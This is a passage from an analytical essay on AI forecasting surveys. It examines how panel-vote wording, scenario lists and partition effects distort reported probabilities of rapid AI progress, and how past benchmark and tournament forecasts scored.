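One critic showed how far apart they can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. She thinks that the panel will recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, but will also call progress rapid 20% of the time when it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

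0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

A belief of 23% becomes an answer of 36%. Even an unbiased panel can give too high an answer. If it makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either case, a belief of 23% becomes 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%. When a scenario is unlikely, there are more chances to choose it wrongly than to miss it, so mistakes raise its reported probability.

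For the question about shares, suppose instead that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will if it isn't. The expected share is again 36%, which is her best answer under the squared-error scoring the institute uses. If the institute scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because she is 77% sure that the share will be 20%. A panelist would therefore need to know the scoring rule to know what to write.

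The same calculation, run in reverse, shows that the published average of 23% is consistent with different average beliefs in rapid progress, depending on the shares panelists expect. If they expect shares of 90% and 20%, their average belief is (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If they expect shares of 90% and 10%, it is about 16%. If they expect everyone to recognise the right scenario, it is 23%.

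Even this assumes that the panelists answered the question as written. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. The institute's own researchers had described the question in two ways that differed from its wording, as a probability in the main text and as something else in a footnote. Other panelists probably made similar mistakes, but nobody can now tell how many.

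The institute corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

Its researchers still defended asking about the panel. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a forecast about the scenarios themselves impossible to grade, but anyone can count the panel's votes. They also trust the panel's judgement more than any one member's. Even an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give a useful forecast of what the other experts will say. Finally, they pointed out that their report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question changed little. The critic agreed that such an error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

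The need for grading justifies asking what the panel will choose, but not asking only that. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might think the panel will choose at random. The critic suggested first asking people for their own probabilities, then for the chance that the panel will choose each scenario. The institute could grade the second answer and use the first to interpret it.

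The economists' survey has a milder version of the same problem. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would call each scenario the best match. If they thought the panel would be wrong about the rapid scenario 10% of the time, whether or not it had happened, an answer of 14% would correspond to a 5% belief that it would happen.

The true gap is probably smaller. A panel is most likely to choose the wrong scenario when the world falls between two descriptions, and then there may be no fact about which one fits better. Most experts would be unlikely to call progress rapid in a world that clearly resembled the slow scenario. So the economists' answers are reasonable evidence of what they believe, and better than the panel's original 23%.

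### How slow is the slow scenario?

Another critic objected that the list of scenarios was incomplete. Even in the slow scenario, AI can plan and book a week's family holiday, make songs that listeners rate as highly as a major record label's, and control a robot that makes coffee. Someone who expected AI to stall well before this point had no "none of these" option. The critic put the chance of AI having all these abilities by the end of 2030 at less than one in a thousand. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

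One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end of the list of scenarios. The researcher added that opinions about the slow scenario differed in both directions, and that some people thought it had already arrived.

The list is therefore complete, but the answers are still hard to interpret. An economist who is sure that AI will stop improving tomorrow would put 100% on "slow", and so would one who expects what the slow scenario describes. The average of 38.6% doesn't show how much probability economists put on stagnation. The description may also influence people who know little about AI, because they may assume that its writer considered kitchen robots the least anyone should expect.

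The critic's estimate of one in a thousand looks too low for the software in the slow scenario, though. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours. The slow scenario requires success on only half of eight-hour freelance jobs, although a client's job may be messier than a test task. The objection about robots is stronger. If software exceeds the slow description and robots fall short of it, experts looking at the same world in 2030 could choose different scenarios depending on which they consider more important.

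### Is there a pull towards one third?

If partition dependence affected these answers, it pulled them towards a third each. With a weight of w on equal shares, a person's own belief is (her answer − w/3) ÷ (1 − w), which for the economists' averages gives:

| Weight on equal shares | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| 0.15 | 39.5% | 49.9% | 10.6% |
| 0.30 | 40.9% | 53.4% | 5.7% |

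The two weights are close to those that the 2025 replication implied for the questions about the hottest day and the job applicant. This effect changes the probability of rapid progress most, and that is the number people quote most. The larger weight cuts it by more than half but hardly changes the probability of the slow scenario.

The answers limit how strong the pull toward equal shares can have been. Someone who gave the rapid scenario 5% can't have put a weight above 0.15 on equal shares, because 0.15 times one third is already 5% and the person's own belief can't be below zero. At least a quarter of the AI experts, the superforecasters and the public gave the rapid scenario 5% or less.

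Of the four groups, the public came closest to giving each scenario a probability of one third, and the superforecasters were furthest from it. This could be because people who know less rely more on equal shares, or because the public thinks rapid progress is more likely than the other groups do.

The institute could help to distinguish these explanations by testing a second version of the list, with "slow" split into "about as described" and "much slower than that". If people's beliefs didn't depend on the list, the two parts would still total 38.6% for the economists. With a weight of 0.15 on equal shares, the total would rise to 41.1%, and with a weight of 0.30, to 43.6%. Sixty-nine economists with such varied opinions are too few to detect a change of that size, so the institute would need a much larger sample, such as LEAP's members of the public. The new item would also measure how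 much probability people give to stagnation.

The form of a question can matter far more than this. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. A LEAP researcher replied that this was mainly a problem with measuring very low probabilities. That is a fair reply, since making 14% hundreds of thousands of times smaller would turn it into a very low probability too. The researcher also said that LEAP would include tests of question wording.

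### AI's impact by 2040

LEAP's members have also divided their probability over a longer list, the levels of the *Technological Richter Scale*. Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for technologies of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for technologies of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Lower levels cover inventions like the video recorder, so a sceptic can put her probability there.

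The Forecasting Research Institute asked which level AI would reach by 2040. These were the average answers from April and May 2026:

| Group | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 34.5% | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

Experts thus gave a 35% probability that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. This can't be compared directly with their answers about rapid progress by 2030, because it allows ten more years and concerns AI's effect on society, which depends on whether people use it.

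The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. If each expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, the experts' average would rise by 0.20, as it did here. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between them and the experts.

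These averages don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

The change looks larger by another of the institute's measures, the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely, which rose from 38% to 53%. But this measure can jump when beliefs have barely changed. An expert who puts 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 changes her most likely level by moving a single percentage point from level 7 to level 8.

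A forecaster who has already allowed for the news she expects shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. One upward revision is compatible with that, but repeated upward revisions by the same panel would suggest that its earlier forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that LEAP's members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities in February 2026 than respondents to the economists' survey had, although these were different people.

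### When the panel expects AGI

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AGI, using a stricter definition than most. To qualify, an AI system must be available for anyone to buy and cost at most five times as much as a person. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

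This time the institute asked for the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This wording avoids confusing a probability with a share of votes. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The median superforecaster answered 2047.

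It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches one half in about 2057. (This is only approximate, because the median probability and the median date may belong to different people.)

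The AGI dates seem inconsistent with the answers about 2030. In the economists' survey, AI experts gave an average probability of 16% to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive *and* physical tasks by the end of 2030. LEAP's experts gave only about a 20% probability to AGI by 2039, even though their definition leaves out physical work.

The two groups are made up of different people, and AGI is harder in one respect because it requires excellence in every non-physical occupation. But "rapid" also covers outcomes that fall well short of its description, as long as the moderate scenario fits them even worse. Seeing three scenarios may also have raised the figure by leading respondents to start from one-third for each, a starting point that people who choose a year don't have. So someone who reads the 16% as the chance that AI will be able to do everything in the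 rapid column by 2030 is probably overestimating what those experts expect.

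## How past AI forecasts have scored

It is too early to score forecasts for 2030, but the outcomes of some older AI forecasts are known. These can show whether forecasters were too confident, which is the only case in which setting a minimum probability improves their scores. Checking this requires knowing how much probability they gave to what happened, or at least which range of outcomes they thought likely.

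### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts through the site Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems.

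For June 2022, the central forecast on the MATH benchmark was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, while the results on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, fell inside. Two of the four ranges therefore missed, though 90% ranges should miss only one time in ten. For June 2025, the forecasters had expected about 52% on MATH, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%, and a system passed the top of that range two years early.

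Hypermind was partly responsible, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result if there had been no limit. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the width. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score a system reached in 2022.

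A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that progress on other benchmarks soon after their release might have been a helpful reference class. The best score on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who knew that could have given a similar jump on MATH more than a negligible probability, even with no idea how it would happen.

Some forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the actual scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and could read his predictions, yet the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Hypermind's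 record therefore does not represent forecasters in general, but two results are too few to show that Steinhardt was well calibrated.

### The tournament's four AI outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) grades the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

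Four of them were about AI benchmarks or contests, and progress on all four was faster than most people expected. The probabilities below come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Each penalty is the logarithmic score for a group's figure, treated as if it were one person's forecast.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' penalty | Experts' penalty |
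|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Even a good forecast may give the true score range a probability of only 10% if the possible scores are divided into twenty narrow ranges. The figures are stronger evidence of poor forecasting if they are probabilities of *at least* as much progress as occurred, which seems the natural reading. A well-calibrated forecaster would then average about 50% over many questions, because results would land above and below her median equally often.

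The superforecasters' first answers about MATH were worse than their final ones. According to Steinhardt, they put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55% because they had not foreseen Minerva, a system that raised the record from about 7% to 50% in July 2022. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, so the forecasts didn't underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy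 considerably but still didn't clearly beat that formula.

### More recent forecasts

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks since then. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, and many of them also gave 80% ranges. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how often the ranges contained the result. For the five benchmarks the figures ran from 70% to 87%, with an average of about 81%, almost exactly what it should have been. (Epoch AI later learned that the result on one of the five was higher than it had thought.)

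The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the combined median was close partly because these errors offset each other.

The same people did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% ranges included it. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI autonomy. All three ratings went up. The average logarithmic penalty for these medians is 0.72, slightly worse than the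 0.69 for answering 50% each time.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel, has already had two surprises. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so models may score lower on later sets, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three problems. The 2030 forecast is harder to excuse, because GPT-5.2 matched it almost immediately.

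The other surprise concerns METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours at the time, so the forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May METR added the Mythos preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecast could still be right, but only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year. Some panelists may also have answered after seeing that result.

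In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviewing her own predictions similarly writes that by early March, her January forecast of METR's 50% horizon for the end of the year already looked too conservative.

Neither LEAP result can be scored with a scoring rule, because a median gives only the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. An expert whose median was 14% might have put the chance of a result of 33% or higher at 30%, or at only 1%, which would be a much worse mistake.

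Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* has a full distribution of forecasts. The options were six AI companies and "another organization", which proved correct. The crowd of 23 forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28% and Google 17%, with the rest spread over the other four companies. Its logarithmic penalty was 1.27, compared with 1.95 for equal probabilities on all seven options. If the crowd had given "another organization" a token 2%, the penalty would have been 3.91.

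### Testing a 5% minimum

Forecasts of the same competition provide a realistic distribution for testing a minimum probability. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* divided the winner's possible score into eight ranges. The crowd gave a 54% probability to a score of 20% to 30%, and 1% to each of four other ranges.

With eight ranges, a 5% minimum for each puts a total weight of 40% on equal shares, so a forecaster multiplies each probability by 0.6 and adds 0.05:

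| True range | Before | After | Penalty before | Penalty after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30%, the favourite | 54% | 37.4% | 0.62 | 0.98 | +0.37 |
| 30–45% | 28% | 21.8% | 1.27 | 1.52 | +0.25 |
| 15–20% | 13% | 12.8% | 2.04 | 2.06 | +0.02 |
| 65–85% | 2% | 6.2% | 3.91 | 2.78 | −1.13 |
| One of the four at 1% | 1% | 5.6% | 4.61 | 2.88 | −1.72 |

The minimum improves her score by 1.72 if the true range is one to which she gave 1%, and worsens it by 0.37 if the true range is the one she thought most likely. She gave the five least likely ranges a combined probability of about 6%. If her relative odds are otherwise sound, the minimum improves her average score only when one of those five comes true more than about 16% of the time.

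The 2021 Hypermind forecasts probably needed that much weight on equal shares, since two of four results fell outside ranges that should have covered 90% of outcomes. Forecasters in the 2025 survey didn't need it for benchmarks, where their ranges were already about wide enough, but it might have helped with their revenue forecasts. A forecaster who isn't sure which group she resembles could instead fix the total weight on equal shares at 15%. This would improve her score by 1.00 when the result falls in a range she had given 1%, and worsen it by only 0.12 when it falls in the range she thought most likely.

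One can treat each of the tournament's four AI outcomes as a yes-or-no question about whether progress would be at least that fast. If the superforecasters had always given both answers at least a 5% probability, their average penalty would have fallen from 2.60 to 2.07, closing half the gap with the experts, who scored 1.55 without any minimum. The superforecasters had mostly expected too little progress, and a minimum can only partly make up for that.

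A minimum also looks best on these questions, because the unlikely outcomes are now known to have happened. Many of the tournament's other questions were about improbable events that didn't occur. On a yes-or-no question, a 5% minimum raises a probability of 1% to 5.9%, which worsens the score by 0.05 each time the event fails to happen and improves it by 1.78 when it does. The minimum therefore improves the average score if such events happen more than about once in 36 times. This may well be true of rapid AI progress, but the tournament gives little reason to believe it of nuclear war.

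### One surprise or four?

The four AI outcomes in the tournament are weaker evidence than they seem because they weren't independent. Language models were improving at everything, so a forecaster who underestimated that would miss on all four questions. If the outcomes had been independent, a well-calibrated group would have had only about one chance in a thousand of averaging 9.7% or less on them, as the superforecasters did, and about one in 25 of averaging 24.6% or less, as the experts did. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the four would count as one, and the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the record counts strongly against the superforecasters' AI forecasts and only mildly against the experts'.

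Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of twenty independent events, and none of them happens. The chance of this was 82% if the true probability of each event was 1%, and 36% if it was 5%. The result would therefore favour her forecasts over a rule of never going below 5% by only slightly more than two to one.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks does not show who is right about larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what it means for research or the economy.

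The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. LEAP's members will also vote on whether progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, which will provide one more outcome for scoring forecasts. Takeoff forecasts will be harder to score because takeoff can happen at most once and forecasters still disagree about how to measure it. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if our civilisation ended early, and the simulation argument has no date on which anyone could check the answer.
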